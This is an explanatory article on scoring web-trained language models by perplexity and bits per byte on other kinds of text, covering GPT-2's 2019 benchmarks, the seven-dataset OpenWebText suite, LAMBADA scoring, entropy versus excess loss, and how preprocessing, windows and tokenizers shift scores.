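# Testing web-trained language models on other kinds of text, and what perplexity across domains shows

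## What is measured when a web-trained model is tested on other text?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers usually train one on a very large amount of text from web pages. Many then measure how well it predicts other kinds of text, such as novels, newspaper articles, scientific papers or computer code, without further training. The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. Researchers use these scores to compare model designs, training sets and training methods. They often take a low score on unfamiliar text as a sign that the model generalises, meaning that what it learned from its training text also holds for other kinds of text.

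### What the model predicts

Most of these models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are typically whole common words and fragments of rarer ones, and a tokenizer splits the text into them. Much of this testing follows the pattern of GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in 2019. Its tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes (a byte stores one English letter) and merges frequent sequences until it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Since every digital text is a string of bytes, the model can give a probability to any text, including text that looks nothing like its training data.

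At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a passage of n tokens is the product of these:

p(passage) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. Testing measures the probability the model assigns to the tokens that come next in a different text, without changing the weights.

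### How a web corpus is made

Raw web text is full of menus, duplicates and gibberish, so corpus builders have to filter it. For WebText, the training set of GPT-2, Radford and colleagues relied on users of the discussion site Reddit to do this. They collected all 45 million outbound links with at least 3 karma, a score that reflects users' votes. After extracting the text, dropping links from after December 2017, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and overlap with the training data would have complicated the results.

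According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI published neither WebText nor the code that built it, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open imitation, OpenWebText. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), they gathered links from Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, filtered out those not in English, removed near-duplicates and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents. The dataset user sytelus, in *OpenWebText*, counts about 9.04 billion GPT-2 tokens in 39.8 billion bytes, or 4.4 bytes per token. None of the listed steps removes Wikipedia, so an encyclopedia article is less certain to be new to a model trained on OpenWebText than to GPT-2.

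C4 and FineWeb-Edu are two other common web corpora. C4 is a filtered version of the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports its size as 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens from a larger Common Crawl collection. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, selected them with a classifier that rates how educational a page is.

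### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To score a text, a researcher runs it through the model and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred. Call these probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The loss is the average of their negative natural logarithms, in units called nats, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Bits per byte takes the same total, expresses it in bits (one bit is ln 2 nats, about 0.693) and divides by the length of the text in bytes, B, instead of its length in tokens:

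bits per byte = (n / B) × loss / ln 2

For example, a model might give the six tokens in "The judge read the verdict." the following probabilities, which are invented. Each space belongs to the token after it.

| Token | Probability | Bits (−log₂ of the probability) | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 3 |
| judge | 1/512 | 9 | 6 |
| read | 1/64 | 6 | 5 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| verdict | 1/8 | 3 | 8 |
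| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | 27 |

The average is 24/6 = 4 bits per token, which is a loss of 4 × 0.693 = 2.77 nats. The perplexity is e^2.77 = 16, so on average the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) points out that a model guessing evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The average in bits per byte is 24/27 = 0.89.

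A few very improbable tokens can dominate a perplexity. If the model had assigned "judge" a probability 4,096 times lower and the other five predictions had stayed the same, the total would have risen by 12 bits and the perplexity from 16 to 64.

Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model cuts "verdict" into two tokens but gives the whole sentence the same probability. The 24 bits are now spread over seven tokens, so the perplexity drops to 10.8, although the second model predicted the sentence no better. Bits per byte stay at 0.89. For this reason, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) prefer bits per byte for *The Pile*, their collection of 22 text datasets. Even with the same tokenizer, the number of tokens per byte differs between texts. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.293 tokens per byte on the Pile and 0.227 on OpenWebText, so a perplexity of 21 amounts to about 1.3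 bits per byte on the Pile and about 1.0 on OpenWebText.

In practice the test text runs to millions of tokens. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tested every model on the same first 5 million tokens of each corpus, cut into about 9,700 windows of 513 tokens, and averaged the loss over all the windows.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

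Such scores are usually called "zero-shot", a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Zero-shot perplexity is perplexity on a dataset whose training portion the model never trained on. The model predicts the next token, as it always does. Gao and colleagues use the term this way when they say that nobody had fine-tuned (further trained) the GPT models they tested on data from the Pile.

In a zero-shot task, the model gets no training for the task and no worked examples. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a document followed by questions about it and graded the answers, without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples available for that test. They also measured how well the model predicts other kinds of text, which they describe as "an initial step towards zero-shot task transfer".

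Zero-shot accuracy is easy to confuse with perplexity because many zero-shot tasks are also scored using likelihoods. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for multiple-choice questions, which is to append each candidate answer to the question and select the one with the lowest loss. The result depends only on how the options rank against each other. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.20, while another gives them 0.002 and 0.001. The first model would have much lower perplexity on the right answer, because it gives that answer fifty times the probability, but only the second model gets the question right.

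### Held-out text and text from elsewhere

A domain is a body of text with its own source and style, and it can be defined as narrowly as one likes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) divides 16 sources into 546 domains, including Wikipedia articles about the visual arts and a Reddit forum on building PCs. Text is in-distribution for a model if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Distribution shift is the difference between the training text and the test text in how common particular words, topics, formats and constructions are.

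The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are relative. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* counts OpenWebText as in-distribution for GPT-2 and two other web-scale corpora as out-of-distribution, because GPT-2 did not train on them. Those two corpora are surely much closer to WebText than computer code is. A web corpus is also a mixture. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website, and that news and Wikipedia were well represented too. A patent from another collection may count as out-of-distribution for a model trained on C4, even though the model has trained on other patents.

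The simplest way to test a trained model is to score it on part of the corpus that was set aside before training. With OpenWebText, researchers commonly reserve the last 100,000 documents. This test detects a model that has only memorised its training documents, and it is a sensible way to tune training, as Radford and colleagues did with 5% of WebText. But the reserved documents come from the same sites and years, through the same filters and in the same proportions, so they share any regularities that the collection process left in the training text. The proportions matter because the score is an average. If one kind of writing makes up a thousandth of the corpus, a model can do worse on it by one nat per token and the held-out loss will rise by only 0.001 nats.

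An experiment by Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, shows how much a held-out score can miss. They trained five versions of a small GPT-2-style model (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, with the same data order and starting weights. The versions differed only in what share of their attention heads, the components that weigh up the earlier tokens, used a sigmoid function instead of the usual softmax. The all-softmax and all-sigmoid versions scored as follows, averaged over five runs. The last column is the change in loss from all softmax to all sigmoid, calculated from the perplexities.

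| Test text | Perplexity, all softmax | Perplexity, all sigmoid | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out OpenWebText | 21.26 | 21.79 | +0.02 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.81 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 | +0.13 |
| arXiv papers | 104.98 | 76.86 | −0.31 |

On held-out text the two models are nearly level, with softmax slightly ahead. On scientific papers from arXiv the order reverses and the gap is large. Perplexity exaggerates this gap somewhat, since an exponential stretches differences at the high end, but in nats it is still more than ten times the held-out gap. Nobody could have predicted this from the held-out scores. The news row shows that text from another source need not separate the models at all. These are small models, and the tweet scores of the all-sigmoid version varied a good deal between runs, so the ranking may not carry over to larger models, but the case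 for testing on several kinds of text does not depend on it.

### Three claims that a low score is used to support

Researchers draw conclusions of quite different strength from low perplexity on out-of-distribution text, often calling them all "generalisation". *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which uses 11 corpora ranging from Wikipedia to European human-rights cases, says the measurement "evaluates generalization to distributions beyond the training corpus". This phrase could mean any of three things.

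The most modest claim is that the model fits the domain, meaning that it gives high probability to the text found there. Perplexity measures this directly, so the claim requires hardly any inference. But it applies to a particular sample, prepared in a particular way, and is safest as a comparison between models on the same text. Some kinds of writing are harder to predict than others, so Gao and colleagues warn against ranking domains by a single model's raw perplexity on each.

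Perplexity is limited evidence for the bolder claim that the model will do tasks well, such as answering questions about a scientific paper or summarising a court judgment. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) comes close to this claim when it scores a model on seven outside datasets "to measure its broader language understanding capabilities". There is a reasonable argument for it. Web text contains questions followed by answers and sentences followed by translations, and Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helps it predict the text. But perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens depend on any skill a user cares about. Magnusson and colleagues found that the most frequent strings in the vocabulary account for most of the loss, and they caution against assuming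 that a better fit to a domain reflects the skills its writers value.

Perplexity can improve on a dataset while accuracy does not. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) compared a new way of representing input tokens with a standard baseline on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to predict. At 400 million parameters, the new design lowered perplexity by 11%, but accuracy went from 23.9% to 23.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

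The boldest claim is that a model's representations are robust. Representations are the patterns of internal activations that encode the input, and they are robust if they stay useful when the input changes in kind. Batley and Saha make a claim of this type. They trained models on the Pile, and at the largest size the new design lowered perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, by 12.3%. This advantage grew with model size, which they take to suggest that the design learns "token geometries that more effectively transfer across data distributions". But the same design lowered perplexity on held-out Pile text by 9.2%, so most of the gain on Wikipedia could be general improvement. English Wikipedia is also one of the Pile's components. Changing the test text would not be enough to support the claim, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, and two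 networks can output identical probabilities while encoding their input in different ways. Supporting a claim about representations requires examining the activations themselves or showing that a new task can make use of them.

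## Which tests are used, and how do web-trained models score on them?

### GPT-2's results in 2019

Testing web-trained models on other kinds of text goes back to GPT-2. Radford and colleagues trained four models on WebText, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and scored them on standard language-modelling benchmarks without further training. Most of the record-holding systems had trained on text from the benchmark itself. The perplexities of the smallest and largest models were as follows.

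| Benchmark | Kind of text | Best earlier system | 117 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (PTB) | Newspaper articles | 46.54 | 65.85 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | 39.14 | 29.41 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | 18.3 | 37.50 | 17.48 |
| LAMBADA | Novels | 99.8 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| One Billion Word | News sentences | 21.8 | 75.20 | 42.16 |

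Three more benchmarks used other measures, such as accuracy or bits per character. The largest model set a new record on seven of the eight benchmarks. Radford and colleagues concluded that models trained on WebText "transfer well across domains and datasets".

That is a fair summary for the largest model, but the smallest, trained on the same web pages, beat the earlier record on only two of the five benchmarks in the table, LAMBADA and WikiText-2. So the result depended a good deal on model size, not just on the corpus. The earlier systems also had different amounts of data to learn from. PTB and WikiText-2 come with only 1 to 2 million tokens of training text, and GPT-2's gains there were large. On WikiText-103, which has far more training text, the record perplexity only fell from 18.3 to 17.48. Beating a specialist is stronger evidence of transfer when the specialist had plenty of training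 data.

The largest GPT-2 model fell short of the record only on One Billion Word, where its perplexity was nearly twice as high. Radford and colleagues thought this probably had two causes. The benchmark has the most training text, so models trained on it had more to learn from. Its sentences are also shuffled, so the text before a sentence barely helps to predict it, and a model gains almost nothing from having learned to use long contexts. Both explanations are plausible, but Radford and colleagues did not test them separately. The size of the gap is also uncertain. When *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) rescored the public GPT-2 models, the smallest had a perplexity of 52.8 on One Billion Word, not the 75.20 originally reported.

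### From five benchmarks to seven datasets

Work on diffusion models made GPT-2's benchmarks a routine test for small research models. Diffusion models generate text by filling in or replacing tokens throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023) trained diffusion models on OpenWebText and compared them with GPT-2 on the five benchmarks in the table. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) and *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used the same five.

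In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) dropped one of the two WikiText datasets and added AG News and two collections of scientific papers, from PubMed and arXiv. The resulting seven datasets are now the usual tests for small models trained on OpenWebText. Dropping the second WikiText probably loses no information, since every GPT-2 model scores the same on both in *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling*.

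Three of the seven tests are news text. PTB consists of Wall Street Journal articles in lower case, with most punctuation removed, a placeholder for every rare word and the letter N for every number. LM1B, another name for One Billion Word, has shuffled sentences and spaces around its punctuation. AG News consists of short news items with topic labels. People mostly use it to train and test classifiers, but the labels aren't used here.

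A detokenizer reverses some of this preprocessing before scoring. A data loader on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes such rules for every dataset in the suite except AG News. For PTB, it reattaches "n't" to its verb, turns each N into a 1 and turns each rare-word placeholder into a question mark. If the newspaper wrote "profits rose from $3.2 million to $4.7 million", the model is scored on "profits rose from $1 million to $1 million".

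That is closer to ordinary text than a string of Ns, but newspapers don't print text this way, so a PTB score partly reflects how well a model copes with an odd format. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* rescored the GPT-2 models, and its results suggest that the format matters. The 774-million-parameter model did worse on PTB than the smallest model (139.4 against 130.0), although it did better on all the other benchmarks. In Radford and colleagues' scoring, PTB perplexity fell with every increase in model size.

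The WikiText articles need less repair. The loader uses the raw version, which keeps rare words, and its main repair is to rejoin punctuation that the dataset had split off, such as hyphens written as "@-@".

The PubMed and arXiv sets have lost more of their original text and formatting than the other sets. Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*, built them to train systems that summarise papers, with each abstract as the reference summary. The papers average 3,016 words in the PubMed set and 4,938 in the arXiv set. Cohan and colleagues removed figures, tables and every section after the conclusion, and replaced formulas and citation markers with placeholders. The samples in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "scientific_papers"* are all in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and placeholders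 such as "@xmath0" for formulas. One PubMed article begins "approximately , one - third of patients". According to Hugging Face's *PubMed dataset for summarization*, the original data was already split into tokens this way.

For both sets, the loader applies the WikiText rules and then the LM1B rules. These reattach the comma in that PubMed sentence but leave "one - third" as it is, and no rule could restore the capitals or the formulas. Perplexity on this arXiv set therefore measures how well a model predicts the prose around the mathematics, and hardly involves the mathematics. The placeholders are probably easy to predict because their numbers increase through a paper, so a model that has just read "@xmath8" and "@xmath9" can predict most of "@xmath10". This would lower the perplexity, while the missing capitals and stray spaces would raise it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

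The seventh dataset, LAMBADA, consists of short passages from novels and stands in for books.

### From text to perplexity

The procedure that Sahoo and colleagues describe has few steps:

1. Apply the dataset's detokenizer to each text.
2. Convert the texts to tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and join them into one long sequence.
3. Cut the sequence into windows of 1,024 tokens, the length the model trained on.
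4. Run the model on each window.
5. Average the loss over all the windows and take its exponential.

Joining texts and cutting them into windows makes the test simple to run on any text, but it changes the model's task. The average arXiv paper fills about five windows or more, and the model starts each window without access to the earlier text. A window of LAMBADA holds about 13 passages from different novels. Sahoo and colleagues put no marker between texts, so the model has to infer where one text ends and the next begins, and on LM1B it has to do this at every sentence.

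GPT-2's original perplexities were computed with a sliding window. Successive windows overlap, so the model can use earlier text to predict tokens that would otherwise fall near the start of a window. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* recomputed the perplexities without a sliding window, except on One Billion Word, where the public implementations behaved unexpectedly. The smallest model's perplexity rose from 35.13 to 45.04 on LAMBADA and from 65.85 to 138.43 on PTB. The paper attributes the higher values to the missing sliding window, though a doubling on PTB seems like a lot for that change alone.

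Radford and colleagues also averaged the log-probability over a different unit. They used each benchmark's traditional unit, which is the word for most of these datasets, while the five steps above use the GPT-2 token. Since some words take more than one token, the same predictions give a higher perplexity per word than per token. At 1.1 tokens per word, for example, a perplexity of 25.75 per token would be 35.6 per word.

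Papers that name the same seven datasets may still score slightly different text. Sahoo and colleagues say they used the validation portion of each dataset and applied two detokenizers to AG News. The loader on Hugging Face, which belongs to a later project, uses the test portions of LM1B, AG News and LAMBADA and applies no detokenizer to AG News. It also adds an end marker after every text. Each of these choices is defensible, but comparing scores between papers is less safe than comparing them within one paper that treats every model the same way.

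### Two ways to score LAMBADA

Researchers publish two quite different numbers as LAMBADA results. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) built the test, described in *The LAMBADA dataset*, to measure whether a model can use context beyond the current sentence. They took passages from unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would not help, and discarded every passage where any of four language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. People then tried to guess the last word of the remaining passages. The researchers kept a passage if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and ten guesses from the final sentence alone were all wrong. About one passage in 25 met these conditions, which left 10,022 passages averaging 75 tokens.

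In one passage, musicians strike up a jig, people begin to dance, and the narrator's feet start tapping. The final sentence begins "Aside from writing, I've always loved", and the missing word is "dancing". More than 80% of the passages contain the missing word, or another form of it, earlier in the text, and nearly half of the missing words are names.

The original scoring method for the dataset covers only the last word of each passage, with the rest as context, and GPT-2's score of 8.63 was measured this way. The seven-dataset suite scores predictions for the whole passage, so the last word is just one of about 75 tokens in the average.

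The selection makes the last word unusual. The four models used for filtering had a last-word perplexity above 571 by construction (1 divided by 0.00175), but people who had read the passage found the same words easy. A model that can find a name from three sentences back and put it in the right place will do very well on them. The other 74 tokens are ordinary fiction, in which a character might say or do almost anything, which limits how well any model can predict them.

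A better model therefore improves the two scores by different amounts. Between GPT-2's smallest version and the one about six times as large, last-word perplexity fell from 35.13 to 10.87, or 1.17 nats. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* rescored them, apparently over whole passages, and found that perplexity fell only from 44.7 to 34.0, or 0.27 nats. An improvement of 1.17 nats on one token in 75 lowers the average by 0.016 nats, so almost all of the 0.27 must have come from the rest of the text. Last-word perplexity mainly measures how well a model uses context, while whole-passage perplexity mainly measures how well it fits a certain kind of novel. The passages are not typical even of fiction, since Paperno and colleagues rejected 24 of every 25 they showed to people.

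### The standard baseline

Papers that use the suite usually compare a new model with an autoregressive baseline, most often the one from Sahoo and colleagues. It has 12 layers and the same width as the smallest GPT-2. It was trained on 262 billion tokens of OpenWebText, or about 29 passes through the corpus. (The caption above the seven scores gives 524 billion, which is the number of tokens the diffusion models processed, half of them masked on average.) The losses below are calculated from the published perplexities.

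| Test text | Perplexity | Loss (nats per token) | Loss above OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out OpenWebText | 17.54 | 2.86 | |
| WikiText | 25.75 | 3.25 | 0.38 |
| arXiv | 41.73 | 3.73 | 0.87 |
| PubMed | 49.01 | 3.89 | 1.03 |
| LM1B | 51.25 | 3.94 | 1.07 |
| LAMBADA | 51.28 | 3.94 | 1.07 |
| AG News | 52.09 | 3.95 | 1.09 |
| PTB | 82.05 | 4.41 | 1.54 |

The model has a higher loss per token on all seven texts than on held-out web text, but it does far better than chance on all of them. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token. So much of what the model learned from OpenWebText is useful on Wikipedia, news, novels and papers, at least for predicting the next token. The row can be fairly compared with the scores of another model that has the same training text, tokenizer, test text and windows.

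The scores in the last column depend on how predictable each text is and how it is formatted, as well as on how far the domain is from the training data. Sahoo and colleagues suppose that the scientific papers and LAMBADA are farther from OpenWebText than the other datasets are. This seems right for the papers, since news is common on the web and lower-case physics text with the formulas removed is rare. Yet the model's perplexity is lower on arXiv than on any of the three news datasets. Format matters because a window can contain up to a thousand tokens of relevant context from a paper, while a window of LM1B contains a few dozen unrelated sentences.

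The row also doesn't show how much of each loss a better-suited model could have avoided. GPT-2's 2019 table was more informative because it had a column for systems trained on the benchmark, which the seven-dataset row lacks. However, Sahoo and colleagues did train an autoregressive model of similar size on LM1B itself, and it reached a perplexity of 22.32 there. That isn't directly comparable with the web-trained model's 51.25, because the LM1B model used a different tokenizer, which ignores capitals, and windows of only 128 tokens. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the web-trained model does poorly on LM1B largely because the text differs from its training data, and not simply because the sentences are hard. There is no similar comparison for the other six datasets.

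The row also doesn't show whether this model is better or worse than GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 has the same depth and width and was trained on WebText, the corpus that OpenWebText imitates. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* reports perplexities for it, without a sliding window, of 41.60 on WikiText-103, 138.43 on PTB and 45.04 on LAMBADA. The baseline scores much better than this on Wikipedia and PTB and somewhat worse on novels. Radford and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from WebText, which may explain part of the gap on Wikipedia. Longer training, or small differences in how the two groups prepared the text, could account for the rest. The two models differ by 0.48 nats on Wikipedia, more than the 0.38 nats between the baseline's own scores on WikiText and on held-out web text.

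## What besides unfamiliar text changes the score?

The standard baseline's perplexity ranges from 25.75 on WikiText to 82.05 on PTB. This spread reflects more than how unfamiliar each text is to a model trained on web pages. Some text is hard to predict even for a reader who knows the domain perfectly. The score also depends on how researchers prepare the text, cut it into windows, count its length and average the results. In addition, a model may have trained on some of the test text.

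### Entropy and excess loss

Suppose that in some domain a token follows a given context with true probability p, and that a model gives it probability q. The model's expected loss in that context is the average of −ln q over the possible next tokens, weighted by how often each one really occurs:

loss = Σ p × (−ln q)

Because −ln q equals −ln p + ln (p/q), the sum splits in two:

loss = Σ p × (−ln p) + Σ p × ln (p/q)

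The same split holds after averaging over all the contexts in the domain. The first part is the domain's entropy, which is the loss of a perfect model, one whose probabilities match the true ones. The second part is the model's excess loss, which it incurs because its probabilities are wrong. Information theorists call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So:

loss on a domain = entropy of the domain + excess loss of the model

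Excess loss is Σ p × ln (q/p) with its sign reversed, and it can't be negative. The logarithm of a number is at most that number minus 1, so the sum is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is zero.

Perplexity reflects a model's total loss, which is the entropy of the text plus the model's excess loss, but only the excess shows how badly the model fits a domain. A record of fair coin tosses has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, so even a perfect model has a perplexity of 2. A text that repeats one token forever has zero entropy. A model that gives that token a probability of only 0.6 fits the text badly, yet its perplexity is 1.67, lower than the perfect model's 2 on the coin tosses.

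The same can happen with ordinary text. In this invented example, one model reads contracts, which are formulaic, and poems, which are not.

| Domain | Entropy (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Poems | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 37 |

The model has higher perplexity on poems than on contracts, although it fits poems better. Further training on each kind of text could lower its loss by at most 0.5 nats on contracts and 0.2 nats on poems.

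Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem. The text's entropy is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. For instance, the 0.31-nat gap between the softmax and sigmoid models on arXiv papers is not due to how predictable the papers are.

### Estimating the excess loss

We can't calculate a natural domain's entropy directly because we don't know the true probabilities of its text. But the loss of a specialist model, one trained on the domain itself, gives an upper limit, because that loss is the entropy plus the specialist's own excess loss. A web-trained model's excess loss is therefore at least its loss minus the specialist's.

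GPT-2's one failure in 2019 was on One Billion Word, where its perplexity of 42.16 per word is a loss of 3.74 nats. The record of 21.8, set by a model trained on the benchmark, is a loss of 3.08, so GPT-2's excess loss was at least 0.66 nats per word. The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, which raises the entropy, but both models had to predict the same shuffled sentences. Shuffling can only have added to the gap if GPT-2 handles isolated sentences worse than a model trained on them.

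The argument depends on the specialist not having trained on the test sentences. Radford and colleagues found that 13.2% of the eight-word sequences in the benchmark's test set also occur in its training set, so the specialist's score may be too good. In the extreme case where it predicted 13.2% of the words perfectly, its loss on the rest would be 3.55 nats. If GPT-2's average loss on those remaining words were the same as on the whole test set, the gap would shrink from 0.66 to 0.19 nats. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many of the matches are common phrases. Some excess loss remains either way, but 0.66 nats is not quite a guaranteed minimum.

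The method gives no useful limit on GPT-2's excess loss when the specialist is the weaker model. On PTB, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.76 and the best earlier system 46.54, which shows only that the earlier system had an excess loss of at least 0.26 nats per word. GPT-2's own excess loss could be large or small.

Another approach is to extrapolate from many models of different sizes. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) scored 80 models by compression rate, which is the size of a text after ideal compression with the model's probabilities, as a percentage of its original size. For each type of text, they fitted a curve that falls towards a floor as model size increases. The floor was 4.04% for code (0.32 bits per byte, since a byte has 8 bits) and 6.12% for news (0.49 bits per byte). If these estimates are roughly right, even an extremely large model would score worse on news than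 on code.

These floors are only rough estimates of entropy. The curve describes models trained with recent data and methods, and better methods could lower the floor. The extrapolation for fiction is also very long. The fitted floor for fiction is 6.00%, slightly below the floor for news, although the best model overall scored 9.17% on fiction and 7.46% on news. By the fitted formula, a model would need about 158 trillion parameters to come within one point of the fiction floor, and the largest model tested had 36 billion.

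### How the text was prepared

Perplexity is measured on the text as the model receives it, including any damage done in preparing it. A detokenizer repairs some of this damage. GPT-2's detokenizers lowered its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, according to Radford and colleagues, who describe them as a simple form of domain adaptation. They help because preparation leaves marks that the model rarely saw in training. For example, the placeholder for rare words occurs throughout PTB but only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText, GPT-2's training data.

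A drop of a few points in perplexity matters more when the starting score is low. A 2.5-point drop from 19.98 to 17.48, GPT-2's score on WikiText-103, would be a gain of 0.13 nats per word, but the same drop from 44.66 to 42.16, its score on One Billion Word, would be a gain of only 0.06.

Larger effects are possible. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a blog post on reproducing GPT-2's scores, reports a last-word perplexity of 16.0 on LAMBADA for the largest GPT-2 model, while OpenAI reported 8.63, a difference of 0.62 nats. The post used a copy of LAMBADA in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, and OpenAI used one without this preprocessing. The format is probably the main reason for the gap, but other differences may have contributed, since the post also used a different portion of the dataset and OpenAI did not publish its scoring code.

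In Paloma, a benchmark of 546 domains, Magnusson and colleagues found that one model's perplexity differed by a factor of more than 20,000 between two overlapping collections of academic papers that had been prepared differently. They warn that two domains may differ because of how the text was collected and cleaned, rather than how it was written.

### How much context the model gets

A model predicts better when it has more preceding text. Skeptric measured this for the largest GPT-2 model on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia, including markup. The average loss on the next token was 6.65 nats after one token of context, 3.39 after 20, and 2.31 after 1,024. Some of this decline is due to the text rather than the model, because even a perfect model could predict little from a single word.

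Domains with short documents tend to get higher perplexities because the model has less context to predict from. Paloma includes posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation, and whole discussion threads from the message board 4chan. Perplexity is high on Gab and lower on 4chan. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to length, since Gab posts are as short as tweets, while a long thread gives the model plenty of context. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models know the language of one community better than that of the other.

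Splitting a long document into windows has a similar effect. Separate windows each start with no context, while overlapping (sliding) windows give the model some earlier text but require more computation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared several settings on Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2023. With overlapping windows, the model always had at least 1,536 tokens of context, except at the beginning. The figures are compression rates in percent, and lower is better.

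| Model | Separate, 2,048 tokens | Separate, 4,096 tokens | Separate, 8,192 tokens | Overlapping, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.539 | 7.409 | – | 7.283 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.642 | 7.509 | 7.462 | 7.385 |
| Qwen-7B | 7.768 | 7.662 | 7.606 | 7.555 |

Short overlapping windows score better than separate windows four times as long. Skeptric's figures suggest this is because most of the benefit of context comes early, so avoiding starting without context matters more than having thousands of extra tokens. The choice of windows can also reverse a ranking. Llama-2 scores better than Mistral when both use the same windows, but Mistral with overlapping windows (7.385) scores better than Llama-2 with separate windows of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

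The smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on PTB roughly doubled, a rise of 0.74 nats, when a later test scored it without a sliding window. On enwik8, Skeptric's score for the largest GPT-2 model improved from 1.016 bits per byte with separate windows to 0.969 with windows that overlapped by 768 tokens, a gain of about 0.11 nats per token. The texts and model sizes differ, but the change on PTB is more than six times as large, which is hard to explain by the windows alone.

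The length of the test passages can favour one type of model. Most language models use attention, which lets them use every earlier token in the window. A recurrent model condenses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. When Tan and colleagues compared the two types on long scientific papers, the recurrent model RWKV7-G1J-7.2B had a compression rate 0.07 points better than that of the attention-based Qwen3-8B-Base in the second kilobyte of text, but 0.37 points worse from the 17th to the 32nd kilobyte. Both improved with more context, but the recurrent model improved more slowly, so a test on short passages would rank them differently from one on whole papers.

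### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Tokenizers with large vocabularies produce fewer, longer tokens, which tends to raise perplexity. Li and colleagues give an example with real models, again on the 2023 Wikipedia articles. The perplexities are calculated from their figures for bits per token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens in the test text | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 14.3 million | 5.0 | 0.603 |
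| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 14.0 million | 5.3 | 0.611 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65,000 | 13.5 million | 6.5 | 0.665 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 126,000 | 12.8 million | 6.6 | 0.635 |
| Qwen-7B | 152,000 | 12.4 million | 6.7 | 0.622 |

By perplexity, ChatGLM3 comes third and Qwen last. In bits per byte, which gives the right order, they swap places.

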